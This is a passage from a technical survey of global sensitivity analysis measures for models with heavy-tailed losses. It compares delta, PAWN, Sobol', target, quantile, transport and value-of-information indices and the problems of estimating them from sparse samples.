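The first-order index of p₁ is high because it depends on the squared change in the mean. If p₁ is 0.5, the mean rises by 0.22, whereas p₂ moves it by only 0.005 in either direction.

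Delta is calculated from the probabilities of the four outputs. If p₁ is 0.5, the two low outputs, which had a combined probability of 90%, become impossible, so the distance is 0.9. If p₁ is 0.0005, the two high outputs become impossible and the distance is 0.1. The delta for p₁ is the average distance, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Learning p₂ always rules out two outputs with a combined probability of 50%, so its delta is 0.50, even though p₂ usually determines only whether the output is 0.0002 or 0.0003.

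The index of Dell'Oca and colleagues shows variation across outputs that the averaging hides. For p₁, the index is 0.9 at the two high outputs and 0.1 at the two low ones, while for p₂ it is 0.5 everywhere. The hazard matters more where P is high, but those outputs get only 10% of the weight in the average.

Mean PAWN follows the same pattern. Learning p₂ changes the probability that P is at most 0.0002 from 0.45 to either 0.9 or 0, a gap of 0.45 in both cases. The gaps for p₁ are 0.9 and 0.1, as for delta. Maximum PAWN uses only the largest gap for each input, so it ranks p₁ first, but it does not reflect how large the losses are or how rare the influential value is. In a model where losses otherwise never exceed 1 euro, an input that causes a 2-euro loss once in a million draws would have a maximum PAWN close to 1.

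Restricting mean PAWN to values of P above 0.1 also corrects the order, with scores of 0.18 for p₁ and 0.05 for p₂. The reversal would still occur if p₂ were uniform between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of having only two values. Its delta would rise to 1 and its mean PAWN to 0.68, while the delta of p₁ would stay at 0.18.

No invariant measure depends on how far apart the four outputs are. Replacing them, in order, with 0, 1, 1.01 and 1.02 would leave the deltas at 0.18 and 0.50, but the only large gap would now be between the two lowest outputs. The first-order indices would be 0.10 for p₁ and 0.82 for p₂, so delta's ranking would be the more useful one for estimating the mean.

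A measure can compare whole distributions without being invariant. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, consider the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for distribution forecasts. Under this rule, learning an input improves the expected score by

E[∫ (F(y | Xᵢ) − F(y))² dy].

Each squared gap between the cumulative curves counts in proportion to the width of the output range it covers. In the two-factor model, this gives 0.020 for p₁ and 0.00027 for p₂. The gaps that p₂ causes in the lower branch are large, but they cover only outputs from 0.0002 to 0.0003.

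### The case for bounded measures

Bounded measures protect a ranking from a few extreme runs. Suppose an analyst divides 1,000 runs into 10 equal intervals and changes one output from 1,000 euros to a trillion. The unconditional cumulative curve moves by at most 0.001. The curve for one interval moves by at most 0.01, but that interval has only a tenth of the weight, so the mean PAWN index changes by at most 0.002. The same run could determine nearly all of the sample variance. Chen and Li similarly argue that a heavy tail has only a finite influence on the moment-independent measures in their fire model.

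This protection against an extreme run is valuable if the run comes from a coding error or from an input distribution whose far tail nobody checked. If the run represents a real catastrophe, it removes the information the analyst needs. The analyst can tell which case applies only by examining the run.

Bounded measures also exist when the mean does not. Plischke and Borgonovo give the example Y = 1/X₁ + X₂, where both inputs have Cauchy distributions, which are bell-shaped with power-law tails of index 1. The output has no mean or variance, so Sobol' indices are undefined, but the deltas are 0.31 for X₁ and 0.46 for X₂. This ranking also holds in the tail, where X₂ causes about 60% of the most extreme outputs.

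Invariance also has a practical benefit. Plischke and Borgonovo tested a standard model of radiation doses from buried nuclear waste, whose output spans several orders of magnitude. Taking logarithms stabilized the variance-based estimates but changed the ranking of the inputs. In *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* (2014), Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues argue that analysts benefit fully from such transformations only if the measure is invariant, because an invariant measure gives the same result on the original scale.

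The most fundamental defence of delta and PAWN is that, unlike Sobol' indices, they measure how much learning an input changes the analyst's beliefs about the whole output distribution. In the two-factor model, there is a 90% chance that p₁ turns out to be low, as the analyst already expected, and learning this changes the distribution little. Learning p₂ always rules out outputs that together had a 50% probability. Delta therefore correctly ranks the inputs by how much they change the analyst's beliefs on average. A tail driver's true delta is also never exactly zero, though it may be too small to detect.

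It is hard to say which analysts need delta or the Kuiper measure. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues advise analysts to choose a measure according to how others will judge their forecast. Squared error suits someone who reports a mean and leads to the first-order index, while the logarithmic score suits someone who reports a density and leads to mutual information. They know of no scoring rule that leads to delta or the Kuiper measure, and conjecture that none exists. They show that, for a finite set of possible information, both measures can be the value of information under some utility function, but this function depends on the model itself.

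Delta can still rank tail drivers well. In the earlier product of three lognormal inputs, the input with the largest log-variance had the highest delta, at 0.40, and was also the strongest tail driver. Because each input multiplied ordinary and extreme losses alike, delta ranked the inputs correctly even though it is an average dominated by ordinary losses.

### What each measure weights

| Measure | What raises an input's score | Does the size of extreme losses count? |
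|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol' index | changes in the mean output, squared | yes |
| Total Sobol' index | variance that remains when only this input is unknown | yes |
| Delta | changes in the probability of any set of outputs | no |
| PAWN | the largest change in the probability of staying below some output | no |
| Kuiper | the largest change in the probability of any interval | no |
| Cramér–von Mises index | squared changes in cumulative probability, mainly at common outputs | no |
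| Mutual information | a narrower range of likely outputs | no |
| Value under the continuous ranked probability score | squared changes in cumulative probability, multiplied by the range of outputs affected | yes |

An analyst concerned with a particular threshold can change the output instead of the measure. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) replaces the output with a variable that equals 1 in the critical region and 0 elsewhere. The analyst can then apply any sensitivity measure to this variable. Delta for this variable is still at most about twice the probability of the critical region, so it needs the same rescaling as restricted PAWN.

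## Measures aimed at the tail or at expected loss

An analyst who knows which feature of the loss distribution matters can measure each input's effect on that feature directly. The feature may be the chance that the loss exceeds a threshold, a high quantile, the average of the worst losses, or the choice between two actions. These measures can differ from one another as much as they differ from delta, so the analyst has to decide which feature matters before choosing a measure.

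### The chance of passing a threshold

Let p be the probability that the loss Y exceeds a threshold t. The first-order target index of an input is the Sobol' index of that event, coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if not:

Sᵢ(t) = Var(P(Y > t | Xᵢ)) / [p(1 − p)].

The index exists for every loss distribution, even one with an infinite mean, because the coded output is bounded. The total target index is the total Sobol' index of the same coded output.

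In the earlier sum of a normal term X₁ and a small heavy-tailed term X₂, the ranking depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it | First-order, X₁ | First-order, X₂ | Total, X₁ | Total, X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6% | 0.91 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.0000001 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 100, the target index identifies X₂ as the important input, although the ordinary Sobol' index attributes only 0.7% of the variance to it. X₁ still has a total target index of 0.17 because it determines whether the output exceeds the threshold when X₂ is near 100.

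First-order target indices are small when no single input can make the loss likely. If m is the highest value that P(Y > t | Xᵢ) can take, the index is at most (m − p)/(1 − p). In the investment model, a turbulent market raises the chance of a loss above 20 to only 2.3%, so the market state V has a first-order target index of 0.012, although almost all such losses occur in turbulent markets. Its total index is 0.51. For rare losses that need several conditions at once, the total index is safer to report.

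Monte Carlo filtering also compares the runs above the threshold with the others. Raguet and Marrel, in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, trace it to Spear and Hornberger, who in 1980 measured the largest gap between an input's cumulative curves in the two groups. In the investment model, the market is turbulent in all runs with a loss above 20 and in 49% of the others, a gap of 0.51. In the sum with a threshold of 100, the gap is 0.12 for X₁ and nearly 1 for X₂. Unlike the gaps in restricted PAWN, these do not shrink as the loss becomes rarer, but the analyst still needs enough runs above the threshold to draw the curve for that group.

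Raguet and Marrel favour dependence measures that work on a single sample of a few hundred or thousand runs. One is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. Let k be a kernel for the input and l one for the output, and let (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) be independent copies of (X, Y). Then

HSIC = E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y″)].

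HSIC is high if runs with similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, and with suitable kernels it is 0 only if the input and output are independent. For a target index, the output kernel l can equal 1 when two runs fall on the same side of the threshold and 0 otherwise. HSIC then equals 2p²(1 − p)² times a squared distance between the input's distributions above and below the threshold, so it is related to the 1980 method but smoother. The factor in p makes raw scores tiny for rare events, but it is the same for every input.

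The method suits slow models. In *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators*, Jaber, Chabridon and colleagues (2024) apply HSIC to a simulation of deposits in nuclear steam generators. Each run takes about five hours, and they compute the global, target and conditional versions of HSIC from the same 1,000 runs.

### Smoothing the threshold

A strict threshold discards information, because a run just below it counts the same as a run with no loss at all. Raguet and Marrel therefore also try a gradual weight, which is 1 above t and

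w(y) = exp(−(t − y) / (sσ))

below it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the output, and they set s to 1/5, so an output one standard deviation below the threshold has a weight of 0.7%.

This scale works poorly for heavy tails. For a lognormal loss with σ = 3 on the log scale and a median of 1, the standard deviation is about 8,100, while the 99% quantile is only 1,074. With the threshold at that quantile, a median loss gets a weight of 0.52, so the "target" index mostly reflects ordinary losses. If the variance is infinite, the sample standard deviation keeps growing with the number of runs, and the smoothing widens. Measuring the distance to the threshold on a log scale would avoid both problems when all losses are positive.

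Smoothing also fails with estimators that use only ranks, because below the threshold w increases with the loss and so preserves the order of the losses. In Raguet and Marrel's tests, the smoothed target version of mutual information, which they estimated from ranks, gave the same scores as the ordinary version.

### How bad the loss is beyond the threshold

A conditional index uses only the runs in the critical region and measures how much each input affects the size of the output there. The inputs with the most effect may not be the ones that determine whether the output reaches that region.

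Raguet and Marrel show the difference with Y = min(N, U), where N is standard normal and U is uniform between 0 and 1. They take the top tenth of outputs, those above 0.62, as the critical region. N matters more for reaching the region, with a first-order target index of 0.31 against 0.18 for U. Within the region, both inputs exceed 0.62 but only N can exceed 1, so U is the smaller input, and therefore the output, 79% of the time. The conditional measures rank U first as a result. In their version of the Ishigami function, X₁ and X₃ matter about equally for reaching the top tenth, and X₃ dominates within it.

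Restricting attention to extreme runs makes independent inputs dependent. In the sum, for example, a high X₁ lets the output exceed 100 with a lower X₂. The inputs' variance shares then no longer add up neatly, and the usual sampling schemes for Sobol' indices stop working, which is one reason to use HSIC or mutual information here. Raguet and Marrel test target and conditional indices only on events with a probability of 10%, and they name rarer events as the important case still to test.

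### Quantiles and superquantiles

Insurers and banks often want to know what moves a high quantile. Kucherenko and Song, in *Quantile based global sensitivity measures*, average the squared shift in the α-quantile q(α) when an input becomes known:

E[(q(α) − q(α | Xᵢ))²].

Another version uses the absolute shift instead of the squared shift. In both versions, each input's value is divided by the sum over all inputs. For a sum of independent normal inputs, the normalized squared version at the median equals the first-order Sobol' indices.

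Their clearest example is Y = X₁ − X₂ + X₃ − X₄, with four independent exponential inputs of mean 1. Every input has a Sobol' index of 0.25 and a delta of 0.197. At high quantiles, however, X₁ matters more than X₂, because only X₁ and X₃ can make the output very large. At low quantiles the order reverses.

Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2021), in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, call these indices hard to interpret. For Y = X₁ − X₂, the score of X₂ is the same at every level above the median, which they find questionable. The objection seems weak, because learning that X₂ equals x moves every upper quantile by the same amount, log 2 − x. The index correctly measures how far the quantile moves, but not how much uncertainty about extreme losses remains.

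They prefer an index that Fort and colleagues proposed in 2016. Suppose a forecaster predicts a loss of θ and pays a penalty of α for each euro by which the actual loss exceeds θ, or 1 − α for each euro by which it falls short. The expected penalty is smallest when θ is the α-quantile of the loss. The index is the fraction of this minimum penalty that learning Xᵢ would remove on average.

Maume-Deschamps and Niang (2017), in *Estimation of Quantile Oriented Sensitivity Indices*, rewrite the index in terms of the superquantile, the average of the worst outcomes beyond the α-quantile. If Q(Y) is the superquantile of the loss and Q(Y | Xᵢ) its value once the input is known, then

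Sᵢ(α) = (Q(Y) − E[Q(Y | Xᵢ)]) / (Q(Y) − E[Y]).

The denominator is the difference between the average bad outcome and the average outcome. The index is the share of that difference that learning the input removes.

For Y = X₁ − X₂, where both Sobol' indices are 0.5, the two inputs score 0.09 and 0.70 at the 5% level, 0.31 each at the median, and 0.80 and 0.06 at the 99% level. The level matters even more when one input has a much heavier tail. In the sum of the normal and heavy-tailed terms, the values are:

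| Level | X₁ (normal) | X₂ (heavy-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | 0.67 |

An analyst who picks the 99% level by convention would therefore miss X₂ altogether. Computing the index at several levels shows where the ranking changes, if there are enough runs.

A superquantile averages losses without an upper limit, so it is infinite if the mean is infinite. The sensitivity index is therefore undefined when the tail index is 1 or less, and it can't be used for several of the loss types that Chen and Wang collected. A quantile always exists, but its average shift may not. If an input with an infinite mean is added to the loss, the quantile moves one for one with that input. Maume-Deschamps and Niang also need a finite variance for their margin of error. Even with light-tailed exponential inputs and 100,000 runs, their 95% interval for the 0.06 above is 0.03 to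 0.09.

The scores also can't be read as shares of a whole, because their total can exceed 1. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps prove that the total is at most 1 when the output is a sum of independent inputs, but for a product of two exponential inputs it exceeds 1 at levels above about 96%. For the earlier product with log-variances of 1, 1 and 4, their formula for lognormal outputs gives scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.82 at the 99.9% level. The ranking is sensible and the two inputs with smaller log-variances no longer look negligible, but the scores total 1.32.

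### Shifting an input's distribution

The measures so far treat the input distributions as correct. In many risk models those distributions are themselves guesses, and an analyst may want to know how far the answer depends on them. Perturbed-law indices change one input's distribution by a small amount δ and track the probability of failure. If the probability moves from P to P_δ, the index is

P_δ/P − 1 if the probability rises, and 1 − P/P_δ if it falls.

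Doubling the probability thus gives a score of 1 and halving it gives −1, so the sign shows the direction of the effect. *Sensitivity Analysis Using Perturbed-Law Based Indices for Quantiles* (Sueur, Iooss and Delage, 2017) uses the same formula with a quantile in place of the probability.

The analyst recalculates the probability or quantile from the existing runs alone, weighting each run by the input's new density divided by its old density at the value drawn.

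Sueur and colleagues studied a temperature peak in the hydraulic system of a power plant. The simulation had nine uncertain physical constants. Experts could supply only lower and upper bounds for them, so the researchers assumed uniform distributions and tested that assumption. From 1,000 runs, they found that the 95% quantile of the peak rose as the means of four constants increased and fell as the means of the other five increased. The most influential constant changed the quantile by only about 4%, which suggests that the result did not depend heavily on the assumed means.

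Many distributions share a given mean, so the analyst must also choose which one replaces the original. Sueur and colleagues choose the closest by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This rule fails for a heavy-tailed input. Moving a probability of 1 in 3,000 to values beyond 1,000 is enough to double the mean of X₂ in the sum from 0.5 to 1. Moving less probability further out has the same effect and leaves the distribution closer to the original, so there is no closest one.

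Shifting the mean of log(1 + X₂) works better. An increase of one ninth lowers the tail index of X₂ from 3 to 2.7 and raises the probability of an output above 100 from 1.03 to 4.08 in a million, for a score of 2.95. Raising the standard deviation of X₁ by one ninth gives a score of 0.015. The ranking depends on whether these two changes are equally plausible, which is a matter of judgment. Reweighting the old runs is also risky here. The convergence result that Sueur and colleagues cite requires the ratio of the densities to have an upper bound, but this ratio grows without limit as X₂ increases. The old runs also contain few of the large X₂ values that now matter most.

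### The cost of moving one distribution onto another

Optimal transport treats a probability distribution as a pile of earth and calculates the cheapest way to reshape it into another pile. The analyst chooses the cost c(y, y′) of moving a unit of probability from y to y′. If K(x) is the lowest total cost of turning the unconditional loss distribution into the one for Xᵢ = x, the sensitivity index is

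ιᵢ = E[K(Xᵢ)] / E[c(Y, Y′)],

where Y′ is an independent copy of Y. Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025), in *gsaot*, a guide to their software package of that name, list its properties. It is 0 only if the output is independent of the input, 1 only if the input determines the output, and it remains meaningful when inputs are correlated.

For a single output, the calculation is simple when the cost is the distance moved, or that distance raised to a power r above 1. The cheapest plan matches the quantiles in order, so

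K(x) = ∫ |q(α) − q(α | x)|^r dα,

with α running from 0 to 1. Extreme losses therefore count according to their size. In the earlier two-factor model of a catastrophe, where delta ranked the safeguards p₂ above the hazard p₁, transport costs reverse the order:

| Cost of a move | What must be finite | p₁ (hazard) | p₂ (safeguards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared distance | variance (tail index above 2) | 0.98 | 0.04 |
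| distance | mean (tail index above 1) | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 for any move, however far | nothing | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The last row is delta, and the table omits the division by E[c(Y, Y′)] there. Raguet and Marrel point out that optimal transport becomes total variation when the cost function ignores distance. Choosing between delta and a transport index therefore means deciding how much distance should matter.

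The requirements in the second column come from the denominator, the average cost of moving between two random losses. If the cost is the squared distance, the denominator is twice the variance, and the part of the index that comes from shifts in the mean is half the first-order Sobol' index. If even the mean is infinite, the analyst can cap the cost at some large loss, though the ranking may depend on the cap.

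*The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture* (Chiani, Andreoni and colleagues, 2026) applies transport indices to an output with a long tail, the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air. The study varies 36 inputs over 3,000 runs in each of two climate-policy scenarios. Most runs end with modest removal, but 4% of them under current pledges and 6% under stricter policies reach a billion tonnes a year by 2050. The maximum growth rate of the technology and the timing of subsidies rank highest. But by plotting the runs, Chiani and colleagues found that none reached a billion tonnes with a peak subsidy below 425 dollars a tonne. A transport index covers the whole distribution, so a target index for that level of removal would measure more directly what makes it possible.

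The same limit applies to the sum, where X₂ has an index of only about 0.04 with distance as the cost and 0.004 with squared distance. Both figures are correct, because losses above 100 contribute less than 0.0002 to the expected loss in that model. A transport index ranks tail drivers low unless the tail accounts for much of the expected cost.

### Information that could change a decision

Value of information comes from decision analysis. It measures how much better a decision maker could expect to do by learning an input before choosing an action. If L(a) is the loss from action a, including its cost, then

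VOIᵢ = min over a of E[L(a)] − E[min over a of E[L(a) | Xᵢ]].

The first term is the expected loss from the best action given present knowledge. The second is the average expected loss if the decision maker learns the value of Xᵢ and then picks the best action for it. The result is in euros, so one can compare it with the price of a study. It is never negative, because the decision maker can always ignore what they learn.

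Suppose a firm faces a 1% chance of a catastrophe next year, which would cost either 2 billion or 20 billion euros with equal probability. A safeguard costs 4 million. It may halve the chance of the catastrophe or do nothing, again with equal probability. The expected losses, in millions of euros, are:

| What the firm knows | Buy the safeguard | Do not buy | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing more | 86.5 | 110 | buy |
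| severity is 2 billion | 19 | 20 | buy |
| severity is 20 billion | 154 | 200 | buy |
| safeguard works | 59 | 110 | buy |
| safeguard does nothing | 114 | 110 | do not buy |

The severity changes the expected loss tenfold and determines how bad the worst case can be, but the firm should buy the safeguard either way, so the severity's value of information is 0. Learning whether the safeguard works would save 4 million in half of the cases, so that information is worth 2 million.

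A value of 0 means only that an input has no bearing on this choice, and the input may still affect risk. If the safeguard cost 6 million, the firm should not buy it to guard against the smaller catastrophe, and learning the severity would be worth half a million. A regulator deciding how much capital the firm must hold would also care about the severity. The measure therefore requires a list of possible actions, and leaving one out can hide the value of an input.

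The formula also requires finite expected losses, because the difference is undefined if every action has an infinite expected loss. If a 20-billion loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm should replace L(a) with a measure of how bad each outcome is for it.

### Whether an input changes the tail index

An input can raise the probability of extreme losses by the same factor at every level, or it can make the tail fall more slowly. The difference matters for extrapolation, because in the second case the factor grows with the size of the loss. For example, lowering the tail index from 2 to 1.5 beyond some threshold makes a loss of more than 100 times that threshold 10 times as likely.

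Yang (2026), in *Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance—Covariate Independence*, published in October, offers a test for the second kind of effect. It assumes that for large y,

P(Y > y | X = x) ≈ κ(x) y^(−a(x)),

where κ(x) sets the frequency of extremes and a(x) is the tail index. Among losses above a high threshold w, the chance that the loss exceeds r times the threshold is then about r^(−a(x)). The frequency κ(x) has cancelled out. If the tail index is the same for every x, the size of log(Y/w) should be independent of X among these extreme losses.

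Yang measures the dependence between the log excesses and the input with distance covariance, which is zero only when the two are independent. To test whether the result could be chance, the procedure repeatedly shuffles the log excesses among the input values and recalculates the measure. A value higher than 95% of the shuffled ones counts as evidence that the tail index varies with the input. The method does not require estimating the tail index or assuming how it depends on the input.

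If the tail index varies with the inputs, then as the threshold rises, more of the losses above it come from the inputs with the smallest index, and the sample loses the contrast that the test relies on. To address this, Yang uses a fifth of the data to learn which inputs seem to go with heavier tails, splits the rest into two groups on that basis, and takes the largest losses from each. In simulations where the tail index depended only on the product of two inputs, this version became the most powerful of four tests as the effect grew. A poor split reduces the test's power but does not cause false alarms.

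Yang applied the four tests to 24,944 French motor insurance claims. A worse rating for past claims was associated with higher 95% and 97.5% quantiles. But none of the tests detected an effect of the rating or vehicle power on the tail index, which two of the methods estimated at about 1.2. Yang notes that this does not prove a common index, and the main analysis used only the largest 1,247 claims.

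The test suits inputs that alter the conditions under which losses arise, such as a policy or the state of a market, but not an input that supplies the heavy tail itself. In the sum, the output is normal once X₂ is known, so it has no tail index and the assumed formula does not hold. A risk model with 1,000 runs also has only 50 outputs in its top 5%, so the test can detect only large effects.

### Which measure for which question

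| Question | Measure | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Which input most affects whether the loss passes a threshold? | target index; the total version for rare events | enough runs above the threshold |
| Which input determines the size of the loss beyond the threshold? | conditional index | a measure that allows dependent inputs |
| Which input moves a high quantile furthest? | average quantile shift | a justified level; a finite average shift |
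| Which input explains the gap between the worst losses and the mean? | superquantile index | a justified level; a finite mean |
| How much would the answer change if an input's distribution were wrong? | perturbed-law index | comparable changes to each input |
| Which input moves the loss distribution furthest, in euros? | optimal-transport index | a finite mean or variance, depending on the cost |
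| Which input is worth studying before a decision? | value of information | a full list of actions; finite expected losses |
| Does an input change how fast the tail falls? | test of a common tail index | many extreme losses |

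## Estimating the measures when outputs span orders of magnitude

The exact values in the previous sections came from formulas for simple models. For a real model, an analyst has to estimate each measure from a limited number of runs. Estimation can fail when outputs span many orders of magnitude, even for a measure like delta that does not depend on the scale. Plischke and Borgonovo call this problem the curse of sparsity and note that it can arise in a model with only two inputs.

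### The double loop

The most direct method is the double loop that Borgonovo used for the Ishigami function. An inner loop runs the model many times with one input fixed, and an outer loop repeats this for many values of that input. With 10 inputs, 1,000 values of each and 1,000 runs per value, this takes 10 million runs.

Castaings, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Strategies in Density-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, tried designs that need fewer model runs. One uses far fewer values of each input, chosen by a numerical integration rule. Another shuffles the columns of the input table, so that each value of an input appears again with different values of the other inputs. With r shuffles of N runs, the second design requires (r + 1) × N runs, however many inputs there are. But random shuffling gave spurious scores to the least influential inputs, especially in small samples.

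### One sample for every input

Given-data estimation needs no special design. Like the 2018 version of PAWN, it sorts the existing runs into M bins of one input and treats the outputs in each bin as a conditional sample. If bin m holds nₘ of the n runs, the estimate is

Σ (nₘ / n) × d(all outputs, outputs in bin m),

where the sum runs over the bins and d is the chosen distance. The same bins can give delta, transport indices and the first-order Sobol' index, which needs only the mean output of each bin.

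In *Global sensitivity measures from given data*, Plischke, Borgonovo and Smith (2013) applied the method to NASA and the Idaho National Laboratory's risk model of lunar missions, which has 872 uncertain inputs. They used 65,536 runs and needed about ten minutes to process them. A double loop with only four values per input would have taken about 230 million runs, and the standard design for Sobol' indices about 57 million. Three inputs stood out by both delta and the first-order index, but the one ranked first by delta was third by the first-order index. The first-order indices added up to only 0.42, so interactions accounted for more than half of the variance.

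### How many bins

Wide bins mix different values of the input, which pulls each conditional distribution towards the unconditional one and makes the estimate of delta too low. Narrow bins contain few runs, and chance differences between small samples make the estimate too high. For the estimate to converge, both the number of bins and the number of runs per bin must grow with the sample size.

Plischke and Borgonovo use at least 64 runs per bin and at most 32 bins. Chiani and colleagues suggest at least 100 runs per bin for samples of up to 10,000. The choice matters most below about 2,000 runs. Plischke and colleagues found that using more than 50 bins made little difference.

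Analysts usually give each bin the same number of runs, which can hide a tail driver. In the earlier sum of a normal term X₁ and a heavy-tailed term X₂, the top bin of ten contains every X₂ above 1.15, so the estimate treats values of 2 and 200 alike. There is a general limit for target indices. If an event has a small probability p, the first-order target index estimated from M equally likely bins is at most

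(M − 1) × p / (1 − p),

even if every occurrence falls in one bin. For outputs above 100, ten bins would give X₂ an index of about 0.00001, although the true value is 0.83. More runs would not help.

*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) describes the same weakness for ordinary Sobol' indices. Equally likely bins can be too wide where an input's values are rare but the average output changes quickly, and equal-width bins may then work better. For a heavy-tailed input, however, nearly all runs would fall in the first equal-width bin. A sensible compromise is to use bins with progressively lower probability towards the top of the input's range, as long as each still contains enough runs.

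*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) avoids bins by fitting a metamodel, a fast approximation of the original model. It then holds one input fixed and averages the metamodel's predictions over the observed values of the others. The accuracy of the result depends on the metamodel, which usually has the least data in the tail.

### Why irrelevant inputs score above zero

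Plischke and colleagues added an irrelevant fourth input to the Ishigami function. Its true delta is 0, but with 8,192 runs they estimated 0.060, more than a third of their estimate for X₃. As with PAWN, this happens because a distance can't be negative, so chance differences between samples never cancel.

For PAWN with the mean as its summary, the expected score of an irrelevant input is about

0.87 × √((1 − 1/M) / runs per bin)

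when the analyst compares each bin with the full sample. With 1,000 runs, this gives 0.05 for 5 bins, 0.08 for 10 and 0.17 for 40.

A dummy input is again the simplest check. Chiani and colleagues used a column of random numbers as the dummy for a model of insects in a spruce forest, with 2,000 runs and ten inputs. For insect density, two inputs had transport indices of 0.58 and 0.22. Chiani and colleagues judged that only one of the other eight, which scored between 0.026 and 0.041, might be above the noise.

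Plischke and colleagues also tried a filter that sets a bin's contribution to zero if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no significant difference between the bin's outputs and the full sample. The filter removed the dummy's false score. It could also remove the real score of a weak input, or of a tail driver that changes only a few outputs per bin.

Their other correction uses the bootstrap. The analyst draws n runs at random from the original n, with replacement, recalculates delta, and repeats this several hundred times. Resampling adds a second layer of chance variation to the one already in the data, so the bootstrap average exceeds the original estimate by roughly the amount of the bias. The corrected estimate is therefore

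2 × original estimate − bootstrap average.

As the sample grew from 512 to 16,384 runs, the uncorrected delta of the irrelevant input fell from 0.04 to 0.02, while the corrected delta stayed within 0.01 of zero.

The spread of the bootstrap values also gives an error range, but the bootstrap only reuses existing runs. If none of them reached a catastrophic outcome, none of the resamples will either, and the error range may be narrow and wrong.

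### Kernel densities on a stretched scale

The usual estimate of delta requires densities. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on each output and averages the curves:

f̂(y) = (1/n) Σ (1/h) K((y − yⱼ)/h),

where K is the bell curve, yⱼ the output of run j, and h the bandwidth, which sets the width of the curves. A common rule sets h to the sample standard deviation times (3n/4)^(−1/5), or 0.27 standard deviations for 1,000 runs.

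This rule fails for a lognormal loss with a median of 1 and σ = 3. A typical sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of roughly 600, almost all of it due to a few large losses. The rule then gives a bandwidth of about 160, which is larger than about 95% of the losses, so the estimate blurs them into a single hump. A bandwidth narrow enough to separate them would turn each large loss into an isolated spike.

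The delta function in SALib, a Python library for sensitivity analysis, evaluates the densities at 100 evenly spaced points between the smallest and largest output. In the lognormal sample, the largest loss is typically about 15,000, so the points are about 150 apart and about 95% of the losses lie between the first two. SALib also calculates a separate bandwidth for each bin. Bins without the largest losses get a narrower bandwidth, so their densities differ from the full sample's even if the input is irrelevant. Plischke and Borgonovo use the same bandwidth for every bin in their kernel estimates.

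When all outputs are positive, taking logarithms first solves the problem. Delta is the same on both scales, and the logarithm of this loss has a bell-shaped density, for which the bandwidth is 0.8. Models like the levee model, in which most losses are zero, need another approach.

### Using only the order of the outputs

Plischke and Borgonovo avoid kernel densities by working with cumulative curves. Their algorithm goes through all runs from smallest to largest output, tracking the difference between the share of the bin's runs seen so far and the share of all runs seen so far.

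Suppose there are eight runs and one bin contains the two smallest and the two largest losses:

| Position in order of loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the bin? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Share of bin seen | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Share of all runs seen | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
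| Difference | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest absolute difference between the two cumulative distribution functions, 0.25. The Kuiper distance is the highest signed difference minus the lowest, 0.5. Both depend only on the order of the losses.

Delta is harder to estimate because the densities may cross many times. In a sample, the difference moves up and down in small random steps, and counting every rise would inflate the estimate. The algorithm therefore smooths the differences with a moving average that spans 3M runs on each side. It then adds up the maximum height of each stretch above zero and the maximum depth of each stretch below zero, and averages the totals over the bins. If the true difference dips and rises again without reaching zero, this method misses the second rise and underestimates delta.

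The algorithm is also fast, since most of its computation is sorting. HSIC and distance correlation, a related measure of dependence, require comparing every pair of runs, and Plischke and Borgonovo ran out of memory when computing them for more than about 7,000 runs.

### Three tests on sparse outputs

Plischke and Borgonovo first tested the new estimates on the earlier model Y = 1/X₁ + X₂ with Cauchy inputs, increasing the sample from 512 to 65,536 runs. The true deltas are 0.31 and 0.46. The new estimates converged, and delta agreed with the Kuiper measure, as it should when the densities cross at most twice, which is the case for any two Cauchy densities. The kernel estimates of delta did not converge, and the variance-based estimates became more erratic as the sample grew.

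The second test used Level E, the nuclear-waste model mentioned earlier, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed as a benchmark. It has 12 uncertain inputs and calculates the yearly radiation dose to people from a hypothetical underground store. For the dose after 300,000 years, the scores of the minor inputs separated clearly only with about 8,192 runs or more. The measures also differed in which of the two main inputs ranked first, the flow rate of a stream or the speed of water through the first layer of rock.

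Taking logarithms should change the ranking only for scale-dependent measures such as Sobol' indices. The treatment of zeros may also have contributed to the change. Plischke and Borgonovo replaced zero and negative doses with the smallest positive number the computer could represent, which is hundreds of orders of magnitude below any realistic dose. If many doses are zero, the variance on the log scale comes mostly from the difference between zero and nonzero doses.

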